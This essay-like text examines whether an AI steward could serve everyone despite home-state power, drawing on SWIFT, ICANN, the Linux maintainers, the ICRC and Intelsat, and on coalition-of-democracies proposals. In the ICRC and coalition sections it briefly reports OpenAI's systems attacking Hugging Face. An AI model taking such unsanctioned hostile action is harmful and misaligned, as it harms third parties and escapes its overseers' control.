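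SWIFT reconnected many of the banks in 2016, after a nuclear agreement with Iran. When President Trump left that agreement, his officials told SWIFT that it could face sanctions if it kept serving certain Iranian banks, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). The EU's blocking statute, however, forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions without permission. SWIFT still suspended the banks in November 2018.

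SWIFT cited no legal order. It called the step "regrettable" and said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. This explanation has some merit, because American sanctions on SWIFT could have disrupted payments everywhere. But Euromoney's *Banking* reported that most observers thought SWIFT had complied with Washington. SWIFT had a reason to be vague, because a company that admitted obeying the American sanctions would also have admitted breaching the blocking statute.

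The threat was credible because SWIFT depends on the dollar, and moving records to Switzerland did not change that. *Not very SWIFT* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018) discussed possible US sanctions on individual board members, most of them EU citizens. It described retaliation by SWIFT as unlikely because much of SWIFT's revenue came from dollar transactions and American banks.

SWIFT resisted political pressure in 2014, when it refused calls to disconnect Russian and Israeli banks and said it would not make such decisions on its own. Those calls carried no comparable threat. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to cut off seven Russian banks, and it obeyed. The first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because Europeans used them to pay for energy. The choice of banks thus reflected the needs of SWIFT's home jurisdiction as well as the banks' conduct.

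| Case | Who made the demand | What home law required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN, firms in sanctioned countries | Home state | Refusal without a licence | Excluded unless licensed |
| ICANN, Iran's domain, 2014–16 | Private creditors | Judges could protect others | Domain kept |
| ICANN, Russia's domains, 2022 | Ukraine | Nothing | Domains kept |
| SWIFT, payment data, from 2001 | United States | Disputed | Data disclosed |
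| SWIFT, Iranian banks, 2012 | EU, after American pressure | Exclusion | Banks cut off |
| SWIFT, Iranian banks, 2018 | United States | No compliance with US sanctions | Banks cut off |
| SWIFT, Russian banks, 2022 | EU | Exclusion | Banks cut off |

### Russian maintainers of Linux

Linux is free software that runs most of the world's servers. Its maintainers review changes to particular parts of its core, the kernel. In October 2024 a senior developer removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers, citing only "compliance requirements". Days later another developer, James Bottomley, explained that people who worked for companies under American sanctions could not stay on the list, because much of the project's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States.

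The Linux project's reason for removing the Russian volunteers had some basis in law, since several of them worked for sanctioned companies. But the project removed them before explaining why, which left other Russian volunteers unsure whether the problem was their employer or their nationality. The software's licence still let the removed volunteers copy, change and run Linux, including in a version of their own, but they had lost their say in the version that everyone else uses.

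### Which protections an AI provider would have

A company that hosts an AI model could move its computers abroad, but this would protect users' data only from governments other than its own. SWIFT's move to Switzerland worked because the United States had power over the American centre but not over the Belgian company's records in Europe. A French AI developer could use the same method to keep its users' conversations from American agencies, but an American developer could not, because the CLOUD Act covers data under the developer's control in any country. Iran's domain was safer because Iranians ran the servers rather than ICANN.

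Washington could threaten even a foreign provider, as it threatened SWIFT, if the provider sold to American companies in dollars or rented computers from an American cloud company. The provider's own government might pass a law forbidding it to comply, but SWIFT's experience in 2018 suggests that such a law has little effect when the foreign penalty is much larger than the domestic one.

A narrow technical function protected ICANN because it left little for a government to use. ICANN does not run Iranian websites or read their content, and it could truthfully tell Ukraine that others controlled several of the things it asked for. SWIFT's function is also narrow, but its messages reveal who pays whom, which makes them valuable to an intelligence agency. A hosted AI model has a much broader function, since the same service can help a nurse calculate a dose or a soldier choose a target. The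 provider can see what users ask, unless it has chosen not to, and it already refuses some requests for safety reasons. It therefore can't argue, as Marby did, that judging users is outside its role.

The risk of a split protects a network only if excluding members makes the network worse for those who remain. A payment network with 11,000 members, any two of which can exchange messages, has about 60.5 million possible pairs. Removing seven banks eliminates about 77,000 pairs, or 0.13 per cent, so the other members hardly notice. If the network broke into two equal halves, it would lose about half its pairs. Members who fear a split therefore have little reason to defend seven banks unless they think each exclusion makes a split more likely. Russia and China have both built much smaller alternatives to SWIFT.

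ICANN's case is stronger because its list is useful only if people everywhere share it. An AI model doesn't depend on this. If a hospital in Nairobi loses Claude and switches to DeepSeek, Claude works as well as before for a hospital in Boston. Americans may eventually lose sales and influence as foreigners build their own systems, but they would not lose the service. American users and judges therefore have much less reason to object to a foreign cutoff than they had to object when the creditors tried to seize .ir.

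Letting trusted operators abroad run the model would be the closest match to how country domains work. If the steward kept only a public list of approved operators, the US government could make it remove Kenya's operator, but that operator would still have a working model. However, the steward would have to give operators the model's weights, whereas ICANN gives a country's operator only an entry in a file.

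## The International Committee of the Red Cross as a Swiss body serving humanity

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promises to help the victims of every war according to their need, whichever side they are on. This is a broader promise than ICANN or SWIFT makes. Yet the ICRC is a private body, chartered in Switzerland and governed entirely by Swiss citizens. This combination makes it the closest existing model for a company that wants to serve humanity from one country.

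### A private association with public tasks

The ICRC is an association under Swiss law, the same legal form many Swiss clubs have. Under Article 60 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (Lawbrary), an association with a non-commercial purpose needs only written articles that state its objects, resources and organisation. The *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) require the ICRC's governing committee to consist of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens, chosen by the existing members. According to the ICRC's *Responsibilities and tasks*, members serve four-year terms, renewable twice, with an age limit of 72. They approve the budget and can amend the statutes by a two-thirds majority. Neither foreign governments nor the people the ICRC helps have a vote.

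The ICRC's authority to work in other countries comes from treaties. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which 196 states have joined, its delegates may visit prisoners of war and interned civilians in wars between states, and it runs an agency that traces missing people. In a civil war it may only offer its services.

### Neutrality, impartiality and independence

The ICRC distinguishes three principles that people often confuse. Impartiality means helping people according to need, regardless of nationality, race, religion or politics. Neutrality means taking no side in a war or a political controversy. Independence means being free to follow these principles whatever a government wants.

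An army surgeon who operates on the worst wounded first, even when they are captured enemies, is impartial. But he isn't neutral, because he serves one side, and he isn't independent, because his commander can send him elsewhere.

For the ICRC, neutrality is mainly a way of reaching people. A prison commander who expects delegates to denounce him will probably keep them out. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) similarly said in *Switzerland and ICRC adapt to the challenges of digitalisation* (2020) that warring parties must be able to give the ICRC information without anyone using it against them.

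An AI steward could try to act like the surgeon, supporting its own country's armed forces, as Anthropic does, while still serving hospitals everywhere according to need. But foreign governments would have less reason to trust it, and its home state could still tell it which hospitals to serve.

Neutrality also suited Switzerland. According to an article about the historian Irène Herrmann's work in Campus, the University of Geneva's magazine, the Swiss realised in the 1860s and 1870s that other countries would probably not defend them against an invasion, despite the treaties. By adding humanitarian work to neutrality, the country could present itself as useful to all sides. Switzerland therefore had reason to protect the ICRC and to worry about what the committee said.

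### The appeal of October 1942

In the summer of 1942 the Committee considered a public appeal about the conduct of the Second World War. Bugnion (2002), an ICRC director, listed its four subjects: the bombing of civilians, the tightening blockade, the treatment of prisoners of war whom the existing convention did not protect, and the deportation, hostage-taking and massacre of civilians.

Jean Pictet, a young legal secretary, wrote the first draft, which he later described to the film-maker Claude Lanzmann (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Transcript of the Shoah Interview with Jean Pictet*). By the fourth draft, his text was much milder. Its passage on deportation referred to "certain categories of diverse nationalities" and did not name Jews or Germany.

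The members gave their opinions in writing and then met in Geneva on 14 October. According to *The tragic story of Witold Pilecki* (2019), a book review in The Spectator Australia, twenty-three attended, and after two hours they voted almost unanimously to stay silent. One of them was Philipp Etter, a member since 1940. He also sat on the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, and held the country's rotating presidency in the year of the meeting.

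Pictet, who took the minutes and had no vote, gave a practical explanation for the decision. The Geneva Conventions then gave the ICRC the right to visit prisoners of war but not deported civilians. German officials had hinted that they would expel its delegates if it pressed too hard about civilians. The members did not want to risk their work for prisoners on a protest whose results were "totally hypothetical". Pictet had favoured the appeal but came to accept their reasoning. He thought an organisation had to choose between "justice and charity", because it could not judge governments and also get their permission to help people.

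This was a serious reason not to protest publicly, but it does much less to explain why the ICRC's private protests were so weak. Bugnion considered their timidity worse than the public silence. He quoted the historian Jean-Claude Favez, who asked why nobody had sent a protest letter to Hitler or Himmler, or why the ICRC's president had not gone to Germany himself.

People disagree about how much the members knew. Pictet said he did not realise until 1943 that the Germans were exterminating the Jews. Bugnion had no doubt that senior ICRC officials were aware of the genocide by the summer of 1942. Three weeks after the meeting, Carl Burckhardt, one of the members, told an American consul that Hitler had ordered Germany to be made "free of Jews". He added that there was nowhere to resettle them, and clearly implied that they would be killed.

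### How far Swiss interests decided the outcome

Bugnion wrote that some members feared embarrassing the Swiss authorities, and that Etter's intervention "helped to tip the scales" the way the Federal Council wanted. The Swiss historian Thomas Zaugg went further in *Der 4. August 1942* (2023). Citing Favez, he wrote that leading members had prevented the appeal, among them Etter and Edouard de Haller, a diplomat close to the foreign ministry.

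Zaugg connected the decision with Switzerland's treatment of refugees. On 4 August 1942 three ministers had decided to turn away more refugees, even if this put the refugees' lives in danger, and Switzerland closed the border on 13 August. Etter was on holiday at the time of the ministers' decision, but he belonged to the same government. An appeal from Geneva about deportations could have drawn attention to the refugees Switzerland was sending back.

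In 1996 the Swiss parliament set up the Independent Commission of Experts, a group of historians and lawyers usually known as the Bergier Commission after its chairman. Its report *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002) noted that the Federal Council "personally had its representative" in the ICRC. The Commission found that Swiss relief organisations were often close to the political elite, which kept them better informed but also made them more cautious. Robert Briner, for example, ran both Zurich's police department and the central office for refugee relief. In March 1943 he threatened to resign if the relief organisations demanded an end to turning refugees away at the border, and they backed him by 22 votes to 2.

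Isabelle Vonèche Cardia disagreed with historians who thought the Swiss government had manipulated the ICRC. Her book *Neutralité et engagement* (2012) argues that the two shared political values and believed their survival was linked, but were also rivals and negotiated over particular decisions.

The evidence fits her account better than it fits a simple story of manipulation. The danger to the prisoner-of-war work did not depend on Etter, and Bugnion found that even the appeal's firmest supporters expected it to change nothing. But shared values do not make the decision independent of Swiss interests. If members already thought that what was good for Switzerland was good for the ICRC, the government had no need to instruct them, and a ban on government instructions like the one in Article 100 of the UN Charter would not have helped.

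A rule barring serving ministers from the committee would have excluded Etter, and Polish or Dutch members might have cared less about embarrassing the Swiss government. But Germany might have refused to admit delegates from a committee that included its enemies.

The ICRC later invited Favez to investigate and opened its archives to him. He concluded that it had failed to use its full moral authority on behalf of the Jews. In JTA's *Red Cross admits failing to save Jews during war*, Jacques Moreillon, a senior ICRC official, conceded that in some countries the ICRC had not tried every possible way to protect more victims. But he did not believe an appeal would have helped, and he described the ICRC's information in October 1942 as mostly indirect and incomplete. By 2002 Bugnion was saying nobody could refute Favez's criticism.

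### What Switzerland promised in 1993

After the war, according to Bugnion, the ICRC changed its relationship with Switzerland to secure its independence. The main legal safeguard is a headquarters agreement, in which a host state grants an organisation immunities from its own law. The ICRC's *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss Federal Council* (1993) guarantees its "independence and freedom of action". It restricts all five of the demands that a home state can make of an AI steward:

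| Demand | ICRC in Switzerland | AI company in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deny service | Free to act and to send money abroad | Must obey export controls and sanctions |
| Supply the state | Property immune from requisition | May have to fill defence orders first |
| Disclose information | Archives inviolable | Must answer valid warrants and surveillance orders |
| Keep silent | No censorship of official communications | Must obey a gag unless a court lifts it |
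| Hand over control | Property immune from expropriation | Relies on Congress and the courts |

The ICRC is also immune from most lawsuits in Switzerland, though people can still sue over accidents involving its vehicles, and staff can sue over their employment. If the ICRC and the government disagree about what the agreement means, either can go to arbitration. Each appoints one arbitrator, and if those two cannot agree on a chairman, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses one.

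Switzerland must give two years' notice to end the agreement. Lutnick's letter left Anthropic's foreign users only hours. Two years' notice would not protect a steward from a determined government, but it would give the steward's users time to find another supplier and its lawyers time to challenge the decision.

The agreement protects the organisation better than it protects its Swiss staff. Switzerland exempts the ICRC's foreign employees from national service but promises Swiss employees only a limited number of exemptions during a mobilisation. The immunities bind only Switzerland, so the ICRC needs separate arrangements with other countries.

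A 2020 protocol updated the agreement, mainly its terms on staff social security and data protection, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland and ICRC update HQ accord to boost ‘capacity for action’*. The Swiss government said in *Switzerland and ICRC sign protocol amending headquarters agreement* (2020) that the changes would increase the ICRC's independence.

### The witness who was willing to testify

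In 1999 the ICTY, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, refused to hear a former ICRC employee who was willing to testify. Prosecutors in the trial of Blagoje Simić and four other men wanted the witness to describe what had happened at a place of detention in Bosnia. People sometimes summarise the ruling as saying that nobody can force ICRC staff to testify, but it was broader than that because it excluded a willing witness.

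The ICTY's *Decision on the Prosecution Motion under Rule 73* (1999) found that customary international law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding, gives the ICRC a right to keep such information out of court. The judges therefore refused to hear the witness, although the prosecutors had objected that the ICRC should not be able to silence someone who wanted to speak. The ICTY explained in a later decision in the same case that the majority had held that the right needs no qualifications.

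The ruling put the protection of future prisoners ahead of justice for past ones. If guards expect the ICRC's delegates to give evidence against them, they have a reason to keep the delegates out, and prisoners lose what may be their only visitors. But the judges lost evidence about how the defendants' alleged victims had lived in detention, although detainees who had survived could testify themselves.

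An AI company would have a weaker claim to the same privilege, because its records often show what its own product did, while the ICRC's delegates mostly see what other people have done. If OpenAI had been able to withhold everything about its models' attack on Hugging Face, the privilege would have protected OpenAI more than its users.

### Swiss members and foreign donors

The committee is still entirely Swiss, although the ICRC employs people from all over the world. All four presidents appointed since 1987 had been Swiss diplomats or senior officials. One argument for drawing members from a single neutral country is that Russian and Ukrainian members might bring their war into the committee's meetings. But the arrangement works only while others accept that the country is neutral. In 2022 Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia, and Moscow stopped treating it as a neutral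 mediator.

Under its statutes, the ICRC's main assets are contributions from governments and from national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Dodis, Switzerland's database of diplomatic documents, includes a wartime promise from the Swiss foreign minister to help the ICRC if it ran short of cash. In the headquarters agreement of 19 March 1993, Switzerland promised not to interfere with the ICRC. It was also negotiating its contribution to the headquarters budget at the time, and a memorandum in Dodis dated four days later describes a meeting with the ICRC's president about the amount.

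The ICRC now depends more on foreign governments, above all the United States, its largest donor. In November 2025 it cut its 2026 budget to 1.8 billion Swiss francs, 17 per cent less than in 2025, and blamed falling contributions. Its *Appeal 2026* (2025) allocated about 1.6 billion francs to operations and 199.9 million to headquarters. According to the ICRC, earlier cuts had reduced its 2024 forecast to 2.1 billion francs, 13 per cent below its 2023 budget. By these figures, the budget fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2026.

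GDN Online reported that the 2026 plan eliminates 2,900 of about 18,500 jobs. Swissinfo's *ICRC forced to cut 2,900 full-time positions worldwide* put the cuts in Geneva at about 200 people, but World Radio Switzerland's *ICRC sheds jobs in Geneva* later put them at 240 of 1,130 jobs.

A donor can reserve its money for one country, though it cannot order the ICRC to abandon anyone. Suppose the ICRC has 100 million francs to spend on two wars, and need alone would give 30 million to the first and 70 million to the second. If a donor reserves 20 million of this for the first war, the ICRC can add 10 million from its other funds and still divide the total by need. If the donor reserves 50 million, victims of the second war lose 20 million, even though the ICRC has no preference between them. This is harder to correct when the ICRC has fewer other donors.

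An AI company depends less on donors because customers pay for its services, though this gives it a reason to favour rich ones.

### What an AI steward could copy

Immunity by agreement is the easiest protection to copy. Switzerland has given similar guarantees to other private bodies, including the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2022), which mediates in conflicts. *Agreement signed with Swiss Federal Council* (2019) announced another such agreement with ICoCA, an association that oversees a code of conduct for private security companies. The United States has also granted the ICRC immunities, under a law that Congress passed for the purpose in 1988. So an American AI steward could ask Congress for a similar law.

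Congress would have good reason to refuse broad immunity because, like a broad flight clause, it could put the steward beyond the reach of safety law. Even a narrow promise not to exclude customers by nationality would require the state to give up a power it values, and the ICRC never had to ask Switzerland for anything comparable.

A treaty mandate would be harder to get. States let the ICRC visit prisoners partly because each side in a war may hold some of the other's soldiers. If one country holds 10,000 prisoners and its enemy holds 8,000, both gain by admitting delegates. A country with the best AI model gains much less by promising access to countries with nothing similar to offer. It might agree to share warnings about dangerous models, since an accident abroad could harm its own people, but this would fall well short of a right to use the models.

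A neutral host could guarantee a steward's independence from the host's own government, but the steward would face the same obstacles to moving its chips and engineers as under a flight clause.

The ICRC is protected mainly because governments lose little by leaving it alone. Its food parcels and prison visits save lives but rarely decide a war. An advanced AI developer cannot copy this protection, because a model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems might give one side a decisive advantage. A government at war would be reluctant to let its enemy use such a model, even if the developer had Swiss directors, a treaty and a headquarters in Geneva.

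A developer could instead give part of its work to a body more like the ICRC. It could report the software weaknesses its models find to an independent association, which would privately warn the makers and help the most exposed hospitals first, whatever their country. Intelligence agencies would want those reports too, but a weakness is much less useful to them once most users have fixed it. So the association would need to work quickly, to hold few reports of unfixed weaknesses at any one time.

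## Whether a coalition of democracies can hold AI for everyone

A steward that must obey one government might be safer under several. If ten countries had to agree before anyone cut off a foreign customer, one country's commerce secretary could not do it alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued since 2024 that a coalition of democracies should lead in advanced AI. He wants the coalition mainly to keep autocracies from dominating the world, though he also expects it to share AI's benefits. Some theorists regard states as trustees of humanity, and a coalition of states could claim the same role. Whether it would deserve that role depends on its voting rules and its terms for outsiders, which Amodei has mostly left open.

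### How Amodei's proposal has changed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. Eventually even its rivals would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

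A trustee could not easily defend those terms. A hospital would get the model if its government backed the coalition, while a hospital across the border with equally ill patients might not. Amodei could reply that the offer would push governments towards democracy and so help more people in the end. That may be true, but the patients who went without the model would still suffer for a strategy they had not chosen.

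Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) discussed the dangers of AI, including what democracies might do with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarised his rule that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He worried about four tools that autocrats could turn on their own citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to one person over years, and AI advice on strategy. Because the rule is about what a democracy might become, it restrains spying on people at home more clearly than spying on people abroad.

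Amodei set out the fullest version in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Members would share chips freely with one another, coordinate safety rules, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, later admit countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", and ideally grow to include the whole world. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so the United States could have belonged to the coalition and still cut the British and the Japanese off from Claude, as it did that same month.

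By September Amodei was more worried about speed. AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described the last step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His proposal no longer required China to give up competing before it could negotiate, but it would still deny China the chips.

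### Two proposals that promise outsiders more

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies make three commitments: to regulate their own advanced AI; to share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out; and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two. O'Keefe's coalition would therefore have a duty to share, whereas Amodei's could withhold benefits from a country that did not support it.

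Both men took inspiration from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That programme also shows why a coalition might share less than it promised. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A coalition that remembers this will be reluctant to hand over chips or weights. It will prefer to sell answers from a model it controls, which leaves the buyer exposed to a later denial order.

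*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, proposed that the United States and its allies build artificial general intelligence through a jointly owned organisation, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, in which each country would invest and vote. The main attraction for the allies is that they would own part of the system and so would not have to rely on Washington's goodwill. The organisation could also divide the keys to a model among states.

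### Tegmark's objection that the strategy is a race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns against uncontrolled AI, thinks any plan to build advanced AI first is a mistake. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". He argued that developers are closer to building AI that outperforms people at everything than to knowing how to control it, so whoever wins the race would lose control of what they had built, and everyone else would suffer too. He thought each great power could instead ban uncontrollable systems at home for its own protection and still build the many useful tools without this risk.

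Amodei replies that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they are nine months ahead, they can spend nine months on safety before China catches up, which is less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. If the work takes 18 months, the lead covers half of it, and the other half requires China to slow down as well. Tegmark's objection then holds for that second half, even if democracies use their lead well.

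Trying to increase the lead may make that agreement harder to reach. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei ignores the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. But a country with no lead has little to offer in exchange for a slowdown, and Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

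Some critics blame the language as well as the strategy. A freelance policy adviser, in a reader's letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), doubted that China would negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but conceded that the study had not tested political leaders. Amodei could also point out that, within weeks of his essay, the two governments agreed to talk.

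A race also harms people outside the coalition. A chip that runs a hospital's model in Kenya cannot train the coalition's next model at the same time. The closer the race, the stronger the case for keeping every chip at home, so the coalition would share the least when AI mattered most.

### How Intelsat shared out votes and satellites

Intelsat is the best evidence that a country with a technological lead may agree to share control. The United States and its partners founded it in August 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created for this purpose, held 61 per cent of the votes. Western European members held 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent. Later members could receive up to 17 per cent of the votes, taken from the founders in proportion to the founders' shares, so Comsat's share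 could never fall below 50.6 per cent.

A simple majority would have let Comsat decide everything. For most important decisions, the agreement instead required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. Comsat needed 73.5 votes at the start, so it had to win over some of its partners. If all the Western Europeans voted against it, it could get only 69.5, so together they could block it. But all of Comsat's partners combined held only 39 votes and could never act without it.

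The partners resented this arrangement, partly because Comsat also managed the system and American firms won most of the contracts. After years of negotiation, a permanent agreement took effect in 1973:

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of each member's share | Fixed quotas | Use of the system |
| Largest member's votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Important decisions | 12.5 votes more than the largest member held | Two-thirds of votes and at least four governors, or all governors but three |
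| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition |

With 40 per cent, the United States could still stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But the rest of the board could overrule it, whatever their shares, unless three other governors sided with it. Its share of the system fell to about a fifth by the late 1990s as other countries used the satellites more.

Non-members of Intelsat had no vote, but they could buy capacity at the price members paid for the same kind of use. Almost any country could join by making a small investment. The yearly charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 in the early 1980s. Even the Soviet Union, which had set up a rival system called Intersputnik, used an Intelsat circuit for the hotline between Moscow and Washington. China joined Intelsat in 1977, although it was not a democracy.

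The United States was less generous to countries that wanted satellites of their own. France and West Germany built one called Symphonie and needed an American rocket to launch it. Washington agreed only if they did not use it commercially, which protected Intelsat from competition. The French concluded that Europe needed its own rocket, which led to Ariane. Washington also played a large part in ending Intelsat's status as a public body. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company, which it did the following year. Intelsat's largest member could exert this pressure through domestic law despite the 40 per cent cap and the votes of more than 100 other members.

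Intelsat had good reason to treat outsiders equally, because a telephone call from Kenya brought in money and did not weaken anyone else. The same is true of a model that reads X-rays, but not of one that finds weaknesses in military computers.

### Three tests for a coalition that claims to serve everyone

A coalition might benefit people who never agreed to it, or mistreat people who did. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the people affected authorised the coalition, whether they benefit from it, and whether outsiders can hold it to account.

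In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging such institutions. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution, and it must respect basic human rights, do more good than feasible alternatives, and keep to its own stated aims and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough information to challenge it, and be willing to revise its goals when they do. The standard does not require a worldwide vote, which nobody could organise.

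They did not think a government's signature was enough to make an institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have no real choice. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants to make "the costs of remaining outside" clear. If Kenya joins because it cannot otherwise buy chips, its signature shows that membership is better than exclusion, but not that Kenyans accept the coalition as their trustee.

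Nor would the members' own citizens make up most of humanity. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counts a country as an electoral democracy if it holds free and fair elections with several parties and has freedom of speech and association. A liberal democracy must also have courts and a legislature that restrain the government. The share of the world's people whom a coalition could claim to represent depends heavily on which definition it uses:

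| Countries admitted, by V-Dem's 2026 ratings | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | About 7% |
| All democracies | About 26% |
| All democracies, plus India | About 44% |

India has 1.46 billion people, about 18 per cent of humanity. V-Dem rates it as an electoral autocracy, though many other observers still call it a democracy. V-Dem's 2026 report also moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy. The strictest definition, which admits only liberal democracies, would therefore exclude the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. A coalition would be tempted to choose its members first and then a definition that includes them.

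Buchanan and Keohane had suggested a useful accountability rule two years earlier, in *The Preventive Use of Force*. They considered letting a coalition of democracies authorise military action when the UN Security Council would not. An impartial body would review the evidence afterwards, and the states that had called for action would face penalties if their claims proved false. An AI coalition could accept a similar rule for denial orders. Suppose it refused to serve 40 Kenyan hospitals, citing a security risk, and each spent $200,000 on a replacement. If the reviewers later found no such risk, the coalition would owe the hospitals $8 million. Secret evidence would make the review harder, but the rule would still give members a reason to check their claims before acting.

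In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026), a former UN official, doubted that Amodei's plan could pass such tests. He noted that developing countries appear in the June essay once, as recipients of benefits. Yet they are among those most exposed to AI's dangers, because many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with an engineered disease. He also thought a closed group could not verify what happens outside it. In the nuclear age, countries formed alliances, but they also created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections, which included rivals. Ryan wanted the UN to begin work on verifying AI, with the most exposed states helping to write the standards.

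Ryan acknowledged that wider membership does not guarantee that verification will work. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. A small coalition could probably agree sooner on tests for its own developers, and people everywhere would benefit if those tests caught a dangerous model. This is a good reason to start with a few countries, but it does not justify excluding the others from writing the standards.

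### Pax Silica and the US–China dialogue

The nearest thing to Amodei's coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, India followed in February, and the EU joined in June. V-Dem classifies both Gulf states as closed autocracies, meaning their leaders face no real multiparty election. Washington evidently chose its partners more for what they could contribute, such as money, energy and minerals, than for whether they were democracies.

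Pax Silica does poorly on all three tests. Its founding declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and it gives outsiders no vote, no review and no right to buy anything. Even members got little protection, since Britain and Japan had both signed before Washington cut off their citizens from Claude. The grouping is young and might add such rules later, but so far its members have agreed to cooperate on supplies without agreeing to limit one another's control over those supplies.

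The United States and China began a separate channel in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited President Trump. They agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. In his November essay, Amodei applauded the hotline and outlined an American law that would require testing, outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

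Because the dialogue includes the rival, it covers the danger that Amodei's original entente left out. If it prevents an accident, people in Nairobi will benefit as much as people in Shanghai. But the two countries have only about 21 per cent of the world's people, and nobody else takes part. Kumari (2026) asked in *AI slow down* whether other countries could have a say if these two set the pace. Neither government seemed eager to slow down. Trump had answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The newspaper represents an interested party, and Amodei had proposed talks with China, but the chip restrictions he wants would also keep China behind.

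### Whether several governments are better than one

Anthropic argues that elected governments should set the rules for AI because they answer to their people, which puts a check on how they use it. This is a serious advantage over autocracy, because journalists can expose a secret programme and courts can stop it. Foreigners sometimes benefit too, as when American newspapers revealed the searches of SWIFT's payment records.

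A coalition also improves on a single democracy, though mainly for its members. If denial orders had required a majority vote of ten member governments, the order of June 2026 would have failed, because it harmed the citizens of nine of them. But if a member proposed cutting off Kenya, which is not in the coalition, the proposal could easily pass. None of the ten governments would lose voters' support over Kenyan hospitals, and a member that objected might have to give up something else it wanted. Kenya would then be cut off by all ten suppliers at once, whereas before it might have turned from one to another.

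Voters sometimes care about foreigners, and democracies have paid for vaccines and famine relief abroad. A coalition might include a government that regularly spoke up for outsiders, as small countries with large aid programmes often do at the UN. But outsiders such as Kenyans could not choose that government, or remove it if it stopped speaking up for them.

A voting rule could give non-members firmer protection. Suppose the coalition had a council of 12, with nine representatives from member states and three elected by non-members. If denying service to a whole country took ten votes, the members would have to persuade at least one of the three outsiders. With only three votes, the outsiders could not force the coalition to release a dangerous model. An order to withdraw an unsafe model from everyone could need just seven votes. The country with the best AI would probably resist such a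 rule. The United States had similar reasons to resist a cap on its votes in Intelsat, but it accepted a cap of 40 per cent at a time when American rockets launched every Intelsat satellite.
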